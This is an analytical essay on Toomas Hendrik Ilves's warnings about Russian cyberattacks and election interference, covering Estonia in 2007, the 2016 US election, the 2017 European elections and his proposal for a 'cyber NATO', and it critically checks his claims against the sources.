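# Toomas Hendrik Ilves's warnings on election hacking and Russian disinformation

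## The 2007 attack on Estonia and the 2016 interference in the US election

Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a politician and former journalist, was president of Estonia from 2006 to 2016. Since leaving office, he has warned Western governments that Russia attacks their elections by stealing and publishing private documents and by spreading falsehoods online. Much of what he says is based on two events. In the spring of 2007, about six months into his presidency, floods of hostile internet traffic repeatedly knocked Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites offline over three weeks. In 2016, Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the US Democratic Party and released them during the presidential campaign.

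Ilves was born in Stockholm in 1953 to Estonian refugees and grew up in the United States. He worked as an analyst at Radio Free Europe, the American-funded broadcaster to communist countries, and ran its Estonian service from 1988 to 1993. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank where he is a fellow, he then became Estonia's ambassador to Washington, foreign minister for most of 1996 to 2002, and a member of the European Parliament. After his presidency, he held fellowships at Stanford University until 2020. He is best known abroad for pushing Estonia to put its government services online, which also made the country such an exposed target in 2007.

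### Three weeks in 2007

The attack arose from a dispute over a two-metre bronze soldier that the Soviet authorities had put up in central Tallinn in 1947 to mark the Red Army's victory over Nazi Germany. Many Estonians saw it as a symbol of occupation and deportation, while many of the country's Russian speakers, who made up roughly a quarter of the population, laid flowers there for their dead. On 26 April 2007 the government fenced off the site so that it could move the monument and the nearby war graves to a military cemetery. A protest by about a thousand people turned into two nights of rioting, in which one person died and police arrested 1,300. The government removed the statue ahead of schedule, and late on 27 April the first wave of attacks hit Estonian websites.

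Most of them were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. A server can answer only so many requests per second, and a DDoS attack uses up that capacity so that real visitors cannot get through. The attacker first spreads malicious software, for instance through infected email attachments, to thousands of ordinary computers without their owners noticing. These computers form a botnet, and on command they all send requests to the same address at once. Blocking them is hard because they are numerous and spread across many countries, and much of their traffic looks normal. The server works again when the requests stop.

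The first attacks in Estonia were cruder than this. Users of Russian-language forums posted instructions for bombarding Estonian sites with "pings", signals that check whether a computer is reachable, and later shared small files that did it automatically. Hillar Aarelaid, who led the defence at Estonia's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), called it "an Internet riot" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Estonia cites Russia in mass cyber attacks* (2007). From 30 April the attackers used large botnets and coordinated better. Traffic surged on 4 May, from 9 to 11 May, and again on 15 and 18 May. CERT counted about 85,000 hijacked computers in a single botnet on 15 May.

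The sites of the president, the prime minister, parliament, nearly every ministry and several news organisations went down at one time or another. On 9 May the attacks shut as many as 58 sites at once. They also disrupted banks, in a country where some 95% of banking transactions were electronic. Hansapank, the largest bank, lost its online service for about an hour and a half on 9 May and for two hours the next day, and the second-largest bank was offline for an hour and a half on 15 May. Callers briefly could not reach the emergency number, 112. Engineers responded by adding network capacity, filtering out hostile traffic and cutting off many connections from abroad, so customers outside Estonia were affected longest.

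In FRONTLINE's *Toomas Hendrik Ilves*, an interview the American documentary series recorded in June 2017, Ilves said the 2007 attack "in effect shut down the country in many ways", though he allowed that people could still drive and buy petrol. The damage was more uneven than this suggests. The attackers left power and transport systems alone, and the state's vital databases kept running. NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, cites a newspaper survey in which nearly half of Estonians said the attacks had not affected them. The same study puts the cost in the billions of euros. That is hard to believe, because Estonia's annual output was then about €16 billion and the study itself calls the short-term effects "essentially minimal".

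### Who paid for the botnets

Ilves's case for Russian state involvement begins with a graph of the attack traffic, which staff at CERT showed him after the attacks were over. It covered 9 May, the day Russia celebrates victory in the Second World War. Attacks had been running at a medium level for days. At midnight they shot up, stayed high for 24 hours and then stopped. Ilves told FRONTLINE that he had expected something closer to a bell curve, with attackers drifting in and out. When he asked the staff how such a shape was possible, they answered, "their money ran out". Criminal gangs rent out botnets by the day, for spam or for DDoS attacks, and someone had paid for a day. Ilves concluded that a government had hired criminals, and he has called the attack a "public-private partnership" ever since.

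Some details of his account are wrong. He placed the start of the surge at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at the time that it began at midnight in Moscow, four hours earlier. Moscow time would have supported his argument better, since it points more plainly to Russia. The Inquirer did report Aarelaid's description of 24 hours of bombardment at four million packets of data per second. But other records from the time show the wave continuing through 10 May before it broke off, and traffic graphs from Elion, the main Estonian network operator, show that its total volume was lower than that of earlier attacks. The abrupt end is well supported, however. iTnews' *Russia 'hired botnets' for Estonia cyber-war* carried a claim by ATCA, a group concerned with such threats, that the attackers' rented time expired on 10 May.

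Somebody probably did rent botnets, but it is harder to show that the Kremlin did. Ilves argued in 2017 that ordinary citizens do not run botnets, that someone therefore had to hire them, and that only a government would have done so. Yet in 2007 users of the Russian-language forums were openly discussing how to raise money to rent botnets, and an angry crowd or one rich sympathiser could have afforded a day's hire. ITPro's *DDoS attacks on Estonia "not from Kremlin"* reports that data from the security company Arbor Networks pointed to a loose federation of separate attacks rather than a single commander. The Russian state could still have paid for some of the attacks and left the rest to volunteers, but the graph cannot settle whether it did.

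Estonian ministers gave differing accounts of Russia's role in the attacks. On 1 May the foreign minister, Urmas Paet, said that investigators had traced attacks to computers in Russian government offices, including the presidential administration. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied any state role and correctly said that attackers can fake such addresses. By mid-May the defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, was saying that there was "not sufficient evidence of a governmental role", according to CBS News' *Estonia Blames Russia For Cyberattacks*. In September he described the attacks as "if not government sponsored, then government tolerated", as Alas (2007) reported in *Prank or terrorism?*.

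Ilves was careful too, at first. In a German newspaper interview of June 2007, which NATO StratCom COE reprints in part, he told the same story about midnight and the money, then added that "we do not know who was behind" the attacks. Ten years later he told FRONTLINE that the attack could not have happened without a government initiating and running it. He offered no new evidence about 2007, but was interpreting the attack in light of Russia's later actions in Georgia, Ukraine and the United States.

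The best evidence for a state role is circumstantial. In *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia from the Information Warfare Perspective*, Ottis (2008) considered the attacks alongside the political and economic pressure that Russia was applying in the same weeks. He found "some direct and many indirect indications of state support" but declined to accuse any particular body. Russia closed rail links for unannounced "repairs", and Russian firms cancelled orders. On 10 May, Estonian prosecutors investigating the attacks asked Russia, under a 1993 legal assistance treaty, to identify the people behind specific internet addresses and forum names. *Cyber attacks lead to war of words*, in The Baltic Times, reported that Russia's refusal arrived on 28 June. Russia said the treaty did not cover such a request, but the Estonian prosecutors said Russia had granted similar ones before.

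Without Russian help, the investigation produced one conviction in its first two years. Dmitri Galushkevich, a student in Tallinn, was fined 17,500 kroons, about €1,120, for attacking the website of the prime minister's party. In 2009 Sergei Markov, a member of the Russian parliament from the ruling party, said that his assistant had carried out the attack and called it "purely a reaction from civil society". According to RFE/RL, Estonian officials doubted this because one person could not have run so coordinated a campaign. The Moscow Times' *Nashi Activist Says He Led Estonia Cyberattacks* reports that the same year Konstantin Goloskokov, of the pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi, said he had led several dozen people, who acted on their own initiative. The methods the two men described match only part of the attack.

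Aaviksoo's formula still fits this record better than Ilves's. The Russian government may plausibly have hired the gangs, though nobody has proved it, and it almost certainly shielded the attackers afterwards. In September 2024, Estonia blamed Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for separate cyber break-ins at government agencies in 2020. Postimees' *Estonia names Russia's military intelligence in first-ever attribution of cyberattacks* described this as the first time Estonia had named the perpetrator of a cyberattack on the state.

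### Blocking a server and breaking into one

Goloskokov also insisted that he had done nothing illegal, since his group had not hacked anything. The Estonian court that fined Galushkevich for illegally blocking data evidently disagreed about the law, but the technical distinction between blocking a site and hacking it is sound, and Ilves makes it himself. DDoS attacks "do not breach the computers", as Ilves (2017) told a US Senate subcommittee that March in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Toomas Hendrik Ilves*. They make a site unreachable, as a crowd blocking the door makes a shop unreachable. Hacking means getting inside, where the intruder can read, copy, alter or destroy data. A little hacking took place in 2007 as well, when someone broke into the site of the prime minister's party and posted a forged apology in Russian over his signature.

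Ilves puts more weight on the purpose of an attack than on the technique. Criminals had used DDoS attacks for years to extort money from online businesses, and spies had long been breaking into government networks, usually in secret. He told the subcommittee that Estonia was, as far as anyone could tell, the first nation-state that someone had attacked digitally for a political end, in this case as punishment for moving a statue. He cites Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who called war the continuation of policy by other means. If war is a way of forcing a political decision on someone, an attack that kills nobody can still be part of a war. But this argument applies to the 2007 attack only if a state was behind it, which remains unproved. Allies asked at the time how Estonia could be sure, Ilves recalled in *A Decade After “Web War 1,” Former Estonian President Blasts EU Cyber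 Inertia* (Schultz, 2017), although NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn in 2008.

By 2017 Ilves thought the excuse that nobody can ever know who carried out an attack no longer held. He told Schultz that investigators could now identify the source with high confidence by combining the code with other intelligence, including human sources. The American case supports his claim far better than the Estonian one.

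### The 2016 election in the United States

In a hack-and-leak operation, which Ilves usually calls "doxing", an attacker hacks into a computer, steals private documents and publishes them to harm their owner. Disinformation, which in 2017 he mostly called "fake news", is false or misleading material spread on purpose. Russia used both in 2016. Ilves described to the Senate subcommittee how they reinforce each other when stolen emails appear online, the press reports on them, and invented stories about their contents then spread further than the emails themselves.

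Two groups of hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body. Western governments attribute APT28, also called Fancy Bear, to the GRU, and APT29, also called Cozy Bear, to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Ilves mistakenly assigned both to the GRU in his testimony. APT29 had been inside since 2015, reading material without releasing it, as in ordinary espionage. The leaks came from APT28. In March 2016 its officers sent John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, a fake security alert that led him to a page where he entered his password. In April they used an employee's stolen credentials to enter the network of the party's congressional campaign committee, installed software that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, and moved from there to the DNC.

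The GRU published some of the stolen material through DCLeaks, a website it had set up, and "Guccifer 2.0", an invented persona who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. It passed much of the rest to WikiLeaks, which released about 20,000 DNC emails on 22 July, three days before the party's convention. The emails showed party officials disparaging Clinton's rival Bernie Sanders, and the DNC's chairwoman resigned. From 7 October until the eve of the election, WikiLeaks released Podesta's emails in almost daily batches.

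The social media campaign was a separate operation, run by the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg. Its employees posed as Americans from across the political spectrum, built up large followings and organised real rallies from Russia. They spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements, and most of their reach came from unpaid posts. Facebook later estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts, a figure that includes people who might have seen only one post in their feed. Ilves told the Senate that fake election stories had been shared 8.7 million times on Facebook, against 7.3 million for mainstream news. Those figures came from a BuzzFeed analysis that compared only the twenty most popular stories of each kind, and counted comments and reactions along with shares. Many of the fake stories came from hoaxers who wanted advertising money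 and had no known tie to Russia.

On 6 January 2017 the US intelligence agencies published their assessment. They concluded with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in the election and to damage Clinton, and that he had developed a clear preference for Donald Trump. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Putin had also tried to improve Trump's chances, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. The agencies did not assess whether the campaign changed the result.

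Sceptics pointed out that the public version contained little evidence. Much of what was missing came out in 2018, when Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating the interference, brought two indictments. In February he charged thirteen Russians and three companies over the social media campaign, and in July he charged twelve GRU officers over the thefts and leaks. The July indictment gives names, ranks, unit numbers, the dates of individual intrusions and the bitcoin payments behind the servers. Estonia never had a comparable account of the 2007 attack. No court has tested the allegations against the officers, who remain out of reach in Russia, which denies any involvement. Mueller's final report, in 2019, called the interference "sweeping and systematic" and did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired in it.

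The Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, also investigated the interference and published five volumes between 2019 and 2020. It backed the 2017 assessment, found that Putin had ordered the hacking and leaking, and confirmed that the Internet Research Agency had worked to help Trump. It also reported that Russian operatives had probed election systems across the country and in a few cases got in, though it found no evidence that they had altered any votes. In 2025, however, a CIA review criticised the hurried drafting of the 2017 assessment and said that the claim that Putin had tried to help Trump win had not merited high confidence.

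## Ilves's 2017 warnings and what followed in Europe's elections

In March 2017, two months after the US intelligence agencies published their assessment, Ilves told Congress that Russia was turning the methods it had used in America on Europe. The Netherlands, France and Germany were due to vote that year, and Italy looked likely to. He made this argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 9 March, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Ilves, 2017), and at greater length to the Senate subcommittee on 15 March, the day of the Dutch election. He told the House members that Europe's elections would be "the main battlefield over the next year", according to CyberScoop's *Experts warn Congress of ongoing Russian information warfare against Europe*.

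### From stolen emails to viral stories

Ilves described a sequence in which hackers steal private mail and publish it, the press picks it up, and invented stories about its contents then go viral. The tools were old. In the 1980s the KGB spread a story that the CIA had invented AIDS, but few people in the West took it up. Ilves thought that social media had made such stories far more effective, and that in 2016 Russia had combined them with hacking on a large scale for the first time. Aaltola (2017) described much the same pattern of hacking, leaking and amplification in *Democracy's Eleventh Hour*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs.

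The press can carry a leak to people who would never look for it, and Ilves thought Western journalists had handled this badly. He told the Senate that during the war in Ukraine in 2014 they had felt obliged to "balance" genuine news with Russian inventions. In a FRONTLINE interview in June 2017, he doubted that any respectable American newspaper would have printed letters if the Watergate burglars had stolen them from the Democratic National Committee's offices in 1972. Yet in 2016, he said, people read the party's stolen emails "with glee" because a digital theft did not seem quite real to them. The Atlantic Council's *Russia's Cyberattacks Put Transatlantic Security in 'a Whole Different Light'* summarises a lecture from that February in which he similarly said that nobody would approve of breaking into a house to steal someone's correspondence.

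Newspapers' record is worse than Ilves suggested. In March 1971, burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the stolen paper files to journalists. The Washington Post published some of them. Because these were government records that exposed the surveillance of political activists, the editors had a public-interest defence that they would not have had for publishing much of John Podesta's private email. Editors do not always publish stolen digital material either. In 2024, Iranian hackers stole documents from Donald Trump's campaign, and the leading American newspapers that received them declined to print them.

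For the last step, the viral stories, Ilves relied on BuzzFeed's comparison of the most popular fake and mainstream stories. He took it to mean that fake stories had overtaken mainstream news on Facebook, but the comparison does not show this because it leaves out the many thousands of less popular mainstream stories.

### An attack that a democracy cannot return

Ilves's most original point in the testimony is about retaliation. The argument runs as follows:

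1. A state can answer most cyberattacks in kind. If an enemy shuts down its power grid, it can do the same to the enemy once it knows who the enemy is.
2. Outsiders can undermine a democratic election by stealing and publishing documents and by spreading falsehoods.
3. An autocracy has no democratic election to undermine, and its government ultimately counts the votes.
4. Publishing the rulers' embarrassing emails achieves little, because the state controls the media and can jail people who repost them.

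A democracy therefore cannot retaliate in kind against an autocracy, so even a relatively small cyber power such as Iran can harm a much stronger democracy in this way.

The point about elections is sound, but Ilves underrated how much exposure worries autocrats. *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) points out that the Russian leadership regards itself as the victim of a Western information war. The US agencies' assessment noted that Vladimir Putin had publicly blamed the United States for the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of offshore financial records. A week before Ilves spoke to the House, the opposition politician Alexei Navalny released a film about the alleged hidden wealth of Dmitry Medvedev, the prime minister. Millions of Russians watched it online, and by the end of the month crowds were protesting in dozens of cities. Exposure can embarrass such a government, but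 it doesn't give people a way to vote it out. Medvedev kept his job until 2020, and Navalny died in prison in 2024.

The argument rules out only one kind of response. Ilves accepted that the West had advantages of its own, because members of the Russian elite like to bank, holiday and buy property there, but he doubted that Western governments would use these advantages.

He also claimed that influencing an election's outcome "is warfare". He argued that a state has no need to invade if it can get a friendly government elected abroad, again relying on Clausewitz's view of war as a continuation of policy. But Clausewitz also defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do one's will. Leaked emails may persuade or deceive voters, but they do not compel them. If serving a policy by unusual means were enough, espionage and bribery would also be war, and perhaps so would the broadcasts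 of Radio Free Europe, where Ilves once worked. His more modest point, that an attack can be a serious act of aggression without killing anyone, is much easier to defend and would justify most of the responses he wanted.

In support, he cited a 2013 article by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff. Ilves read it as setting out a single concept of warfare that included hacking and disinformation, and as naming that concept "hybrid war", a term the article does not use. Gerasimov was largely describing how he believed the West had fought, by stirring up the Arab Spring and similar uprisings, and what Russia should learn from it. Many Western commentators made the same mistake as Ilves, partly because Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, had published a translation under the catchy label "the Gerasimov doctrine". Galeotti apologised for the phrase in Foreign Policy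 in March 2018, saying that no such doctrine existed. The article is therefore not proof of a declared Russian plan, though the evidence that Russia interfered in 2016 does not depend on it.

His mistake in placing APT29 under the GRU also bears on his forecasts. *Calling Out Russia* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) reports that in 2024 France's cyber agency noted the group's link to the SVR. APT29 had only spied on the Democrats, so a Russian break-in at a parliament or party is not necessarily the first step towards a leak.

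### The Netherlands and France

The Dutch voted first. Ilves told the Senate that Geert Wilders's anti-EU party had led the polls until the most recent one, though the other parties had vowed to keep it out of government. Wilders's party came second with 20 of the 150 seats, while the prime minister's party won 33. The head of the Dutch intelligence service said afterwards that Russia had spread false stories during the campaign but had not substantially influenced it. Ilves also said that the Dutch were so worried that they were going back to paper ballots, but they had already been voting on paper for years. The government's new precaution was to restrict the software used to add up the results.

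France came much closer to what he had predicted. In March he had warned that Emmanuel Macron, the pro-European candidate, might suffer a leak like Hillary Clinton's, and said French intelligence feared this. By then, Macron's staff had been receiving fraudulent emails since December, and the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik had been promoting rumours about him since February. Some of the emails led to convincing copies of the campaign's login page. One came from an address that differed by a single letter from that of the campaign's digital manager, and offered advice on protecting against cyberattacks. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the hackers broke into the accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues.

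The files appeared online on Friday 5 May, two days before the run-off against Marine Le Pen. They totalled 15 gigabytes and included 21,075 emails. Macron's team denounced the leak at 11:56 p.m., four minutes before a legal blackout stopped the candidates from campaigning until the polls closed 44 hours later. The genuine emails contained nothing incriminating, so the hackers had mixed in forgeries, including one that hinted at cocaine use. A folder whose name suggested fresh material on Macron held papers from 2002 about other people. The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in nearly half a million tweets in 24 hours, though by Saturday many of these were mocking the leak. Macron won with 66.1% of the vote.

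The leak failed because it didn't get the kind of press coverage that Ilves had complained about to FRONTLINE. The electoral commission asked journalists not to report the contents, and the main newspapers held back until after the vote. Jeangène Vilmer also credits luck, the campaign's preparations and French reading habits. He cites an Oxford University study of Twitter in which 46.7% of the links French users shared led to professional news, compared with 25.9% in the American campaign. All of these may have helped, but the case is a poor test of any of them because Macron was already more than 20 points ahead in the polls. A newspaper investigation had done far more to shape the race. In January, the weekly Le Canard enchaîné had published revelations about François Fillon, the conservative who was then Macron's most serious rival, and Fillon's campaign never recovered.

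### Who attacked Macron's campaign

In April 2017 the security company Trend Micro blamed the fraudulent emails on APT28. After the leak, researchers found that the metadata of some spreadsheets named Georgiy Roshka as the last person to edit them. A Russian news site then found that a man of that name had registered for a 2016 conference as a specialist from Unit 26165 of the GRU, though someone else could have planted the name in the spreadsheets.

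The French government's own experts were not convinced, at least in public. Guillaume Poupard, head of the national cyber agency ANSSI, said on 1 June that his investigators had found no trace of APT28. The Associated Press' *France warns of risk of war in cyberspace* (2017) quotes him as saying the attack was so simple that "it could have been practically anyone", though he did not exclude a state. By September, Ilves was nevertheless writing as fact that Russian hackers had broken into the Macron campaign's emails.

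Two governments have since supported him. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 with attacks that included stealing and leaking the campaign's files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). No court has tried them. On 29 April 2025 the French Foreign Ministry said in *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) that the GRU had used APT28 in "attempts to destabilize the French elections in 2017".

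The Americans blamed Unit 74455, while researchers usually identify APT28 with Unit 26165, but the two attributions are compatible. The Nation Thailand reported that the units worked together against the Democrats in 2016, with one breaking in and the other setting up a website for the stolen emails. The French statement is harder to reconcile with Poupard's. Jalabert and colleagues write that ANSSI privately briefed Macron in 2017 about a Russian hack-and-leak operation, and that France avoided naming states partly for diplomatic reasons and partly because it had less intelligence to draw on than the United States. So Poupard's remark probably reflected what his agency could prove and was willing to say at the time, and it did not clear Russia. But the ministry's 2025 statement mentioned the 2017 election in only one clause and did not explain what had changed.

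Ilves was therefore probably right about the hackers, but his account leaves out the Americans who helped spread the material. Jeangène Vilmer found that far-right activists in the United States were the first to publicise the leak on Twitter, before WikiLeaks and Le Pen's supporters took it up. An American neo-Nazi may have been behind the forged documents that appeared two days before the leak and purported to show Macron had an offshore account. On the day of the leak, almost as much of the online traffic about it came from the United States as from France. These people had their own reasons to want Macron to lose, and nobody has shown that they took orders from Moscow.

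### Germany and Italy

Ilves was most worried about Germany, where Angela Merkel was the main defender of EU sanctions against Russia. He reminded the Senate of the "Lisa" case of 2016, in which Russian media and then Russia's foreign minister took up a 13-year-old Russian-German girl's false claim that migrants had raped her. Hackers had also broken into the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2015, and German intelligence blamed APT28. In the spring of 2017 officials feared the stolen emails would surface during the campaign, and the government was considering a law that would let it destroy an attacker's servers, as the Taipei Times (2017) reported.

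On 3 September, three weeks before the vote, Ilves appealed to Merkel in the Financial Times. Nobody had yet used the Bundestag material, he wrote, but "politicians anticipate that this will happen". In *Merkel must stand up to Putin over the hacking of democracy* (2017), he urged Germany to publish detailed evidence of Russian hacking and to call for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. That article lets any member summon the allies when it believes its security or political independence is under threat, but does not commit them to fight. Estonia had asked for such a discussion after the attacks of 2007. Ilves also hoped that China, which always condemns meddling in other countries' affairs, might press Putin in private. That was optimistic, as within fifteen months China was itself under suspicion of interfering in Taiwan's local elections.

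Merkel did not call for the consultations, and no major leak came. Her party finished first, with its weakest result since 1949, and the far-right Alternative for Germany entered the Bundestag for the first time with 12.6%. It is not known why Russia held back the emails, or whether it ever meant to publish them. It may have feared retaliation or learned from its failure in France, the hackers may have found nothing worth leaking, or the operation may have been only espionage. In 2020, German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant for a GRU officer over the break-in.

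Italy did not hold the early election that Ilves thought possible in 2017. When it voted in March 2018, the Five Star Movement came first, as the polls he cited had suggested, and it formed a government with the League, which he had described as wanting close ties with Putin. No government has accused Russia of a hack-and-leak operation against that campaign. Ilves had feared that victories for such parties would break European unity on sanctions. The new coalition's programme called for lifting them, but Italy voted for each renewal.

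He had also told Congress that fake news played "a significant role" in defeating Italy's constitutional referendum in December 2016. The No side won 59% to 41%, and Ilves offered no evidence that false stories could account for a gap that wide.

### Whether interference changes votes

The results in all four countries give little sign that Russian interference decided any of the elections. The American election was so close that even a tiny effect could have mattered, because Trump's victory depended on about 78,000 votes in three states.

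The best direct evidence concerns the fake accounts of the Internet Research Agency. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between how many Russian posts people received and changes in their opinions or voting behaviour.

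Low and concentrated exposure helps explain why. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Even that average overstates what most respondents received, because 1% of them received 70% of the Russian posts and the typical respondent received none that month. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so most of the audience already supported the candidate Russia wanted to help.

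This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a very small one. The 78,000 votes were less than 0.1% of those cast nationwide, and no survey of this size could detect such a small shift. The study also covers only Twitter and doesn't measure the effect of the stolen emails, which reached the public mainly through the news.

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, considers those emails a major factor. In her 2018 book *Cyberwar*, she concludes that Russian help probably elected Trump, according to *In 'Cyberwar,' Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump's Victory*, a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which she directs. She argues mainly that the leaks changed what journalists covered. On 7 October 2016, the US government formally accused Russia of the hacking, The Washington Post published the "Access Hollywood"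 tape, on which Trump boasted of groping women, and WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails. In *The Effect of Russian Hacking (and Troll Reinforcement) on Press Coverage*, a chapter of the book, Jamieson argues that the emails offset the tape and drew attention away from the accusation. Debate moderators later asked Clinton questions that drew on the stolen material.

The leaks' influence on press coverage is hard to dispute, but it is much less certain that the coverage changed votes, because so much else was happening. Mehlman-Brightwell (2020), in *Kathleen Hall Jamieson, Cyberwar*, a largely admiring review, relays a finding that the late surge in negative reporting on Clinton came from the FBI director James Comey's announcement about her emails, which produced a hundred stories, 46 of them on front pages. Comey was investigating her use of a private server as secretary of state,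 which had nothing to do with the Russian hacking. A more sceptical reviewer, in the New York Journal of Books' *Cyberwar*, estimates that all the events of the campaign together moved the popular vote by only about a third of a percentage point from what underlying conditions predicted. But larger effects may have cancelled out within that net figure, and Trump carried Michigan by less than a third of a point.

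Jamieson disagrees with Eady and colleagues less than it first appears, since the fake accounts could have failed while the leaks succeeded. But the leaks' success is unproven, because nobody has isolated their effect on voters.

Ilves was inconsistent about the effect of interference. In March he told Congress that the publication of hacked emails had "cost Hillary Clinton", and that the American electoral process had been "derailed". In June he told FRONTLINE that he could not say whether interference had swung either the American election or the British referendum on leaving the EU, adding, "I don't know if it's even knowable". Yet in the same interview he insisted that it had "affected Brexit". The effect on the British vote is unknown partly because the government did not look into it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported in 2020 that ministers had never asked for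 an assessment of Russian interference in the referendum.

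## The proposed alliance of democracies and the election commission, 2017 to 2020

Ilves thought that if democracies cannot answer election interference in kind, they should build another defence together. In autumn 2017, after Facebook had given Congress the Russian advertisements from the American campaign, he called for a "cyber NATO" in *We need a global league to protect against cyberthreats to democracy*. It would be a defensive alliance open to any genuine democracy in the world. He wrote that he had suggested something like it at the Munich Security Conference five years earlier, when few people took the threat seriously. Ilves (2018) made the case to German readers in *Auf dem Weg zur Cyber-NATO*. He repeated it that May at NATO's cyber conference in Tallinn, in a speech that ERR News' *Ilves at CyCon 2018* (2018) reproduces in full.

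### Why distance no longer protects

For most of history, a country's most dangerous enemies were its neighbours, because armies had to travel, so it looked for allies nearby. Ilves traced this pattern from Sparta's Peloponnesian League to NATO, whose treaty limits new members to European states. But a hacker in St Petersburg can reach a server in Montevideo as quickly as one in Tallinn. Ilves concluded that Australia, Japan, Uruguay and Chile were as vulnerable as Estonia, and that an alliance should choose its members by how they govern themselves.

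He was right that attackers can reach any country, but they have reasons to pick some targets over others. Russia has aimed its most destructive operations at Ukraine. A task force that monitored the country's 2019 election wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Foreign Interference in Ukraine's Democracy* (2019) that it knew of no evidence that anyone had repeated the attacks on Ukraine's power grid elsewhere. Malware can spread beyond its target country, as NotPetya did in 2017 when it crippled companies around the world after starting in Ukraine. But Uruguay has little reason to expect a Russian attack on its elections, so it has less reason than Estonia to take on obligations in return for protection.

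Ilves told Mitchell (2018), in *Ex-Estonian leader Ilves, a cyber pioneer, calls for global alliance of democracies*, that he expected the alliance to begin as a modest forum where members would exchange information about new worms and good defensive practice. It would need a formal structure later, partly so that members could pass the necessary laws at home. In Tallinn he added an idea from Jared Cohen, the president of Jigsaw, a technology unit that grew out of Google. Countries with strong machine learning would supply AI-based defences to countries without it, and those under attack would send back data to improve the AI. Ilves also imagined members linking their online government services.

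He acknowledged two predecessors, Madeleine Albright, Bill Clinton's secretary of state, and the Republican senator John McCain. According to Ilves, both had proposed a league of democracies around 2000, neither proposal went far, and neither was based on security concerns. This account is slightly inaccurate. Albright helped found the Community of Democracies in Warsaw in 2000, but McCain proposed his league in 2007, while running for president, and wanted it to impose sanctions on Iran and to act in places like Darfur when the United Nations would not. Albright's project also showed how hard it is to keep such a group exclusive, because more than a hundred governments, including Russia's and Egypt's, signed the Warsaw declaration of democratic principles.

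### Who would qualify

Ilves wanted strict criteria for membership: free and fair elections, the rule of law, and guaranteed fundamental rights. As a first step, he proposed a conference of the countries that Freedom House, an American watchdog, rates "Free", the highest of its three grades. Australia, Japan, Uruguay and Chile easily qualify.

In Tallinn, however, he also named Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Mexico as developing democracies that showed the community was more than Western, and he had told Mitchell that the partnership should extend to Mexico. Freedom House had lowered Mexico to Partly Free in 2011 and Indonesia in 2014, so both would have failed his test on the day he named them. India has failed it since, having been lowered in 2021. In the 2025 ratings all three were Partly Free, while Argentina and Brazil were Free. Brazil was an odd choice too, because only months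 before he had listed it with Russia, China and Iran as a main source of computer crime outside the Budapest Convention, the principal treaty on the subject. Brazil joined the convention in 2022.

The same test would exclude some NATO members. Freedom House lowered Turkey to Not Free in January 2018 and Hungary to Partly Free a year later. The test would also exclude Ukraine, which was rated Partly Free, although no country had more experience of Russian cyberattacks. Unless the alliance made an exception for Ukraine, it would lose its best source of data. Ilves did not explain who would judge such cases, or what would happen to a member whose democracy declined.

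### Sharing secrets and coming to a member's aid

Ilves conceded in Tallinn that "nations are loath to share." When Estonia reported a worm to NATO, he recalled, the response was "oh, you too?", which suggests that others had found it and kept quiet. Countries often have good reasons to do so. A report on an intrusion can reveal how the victim detected it, and intelligence agencies keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them. Ilves cited Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, as a warning of what cyberattacks can do, but did not mention that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it. Each additional member could leak information, so a worldwide alliance would probably share less than a small one. Cohen's exchange handles this problem better than the rest of the plan because each side gets something it lacks, but a victim would still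 have to let foreigners see data from its own networks.

More importantly, Ilves never said what members would have to do if one were attacked. NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, and obliges each to take whatever action it considers necessary. In 2014 the allies agreed that this could apply to a cyberattack. Ilves told Mitchell that his proposed alliance should eventually have legal responsibilities, but did not specify them. In the 2017 article he asked what a proportional response would be when someone hacks a ship's navigation or shuts down a power plant, but did not answer the question.

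Even NATO's existing promise of collective defence is hard to use against hackers. In 2022 Albania considered invoking it after an Iranian attack on government systems, but broke off relations with Iran instead. If members of a cyber NATO had no duty to defend each other, they would mainly share information, which could still be useful but would not deter much. Distant countries would have to think hard before joining an alliance that imposed that duty.

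Ilves did not expect quick results. He said that nobody was talking about a NATO in 1946 or 1947, and that it took the communist takeovers in Eastern Europe to create one. He told Mitchell that only the United States could put the alliance of democracies together. His later doubts about that country make this condition look harder to meet. "I'm 64," he added with a laugh, and he was not sure it would happen for a long time.

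### Dirty money, visas and families

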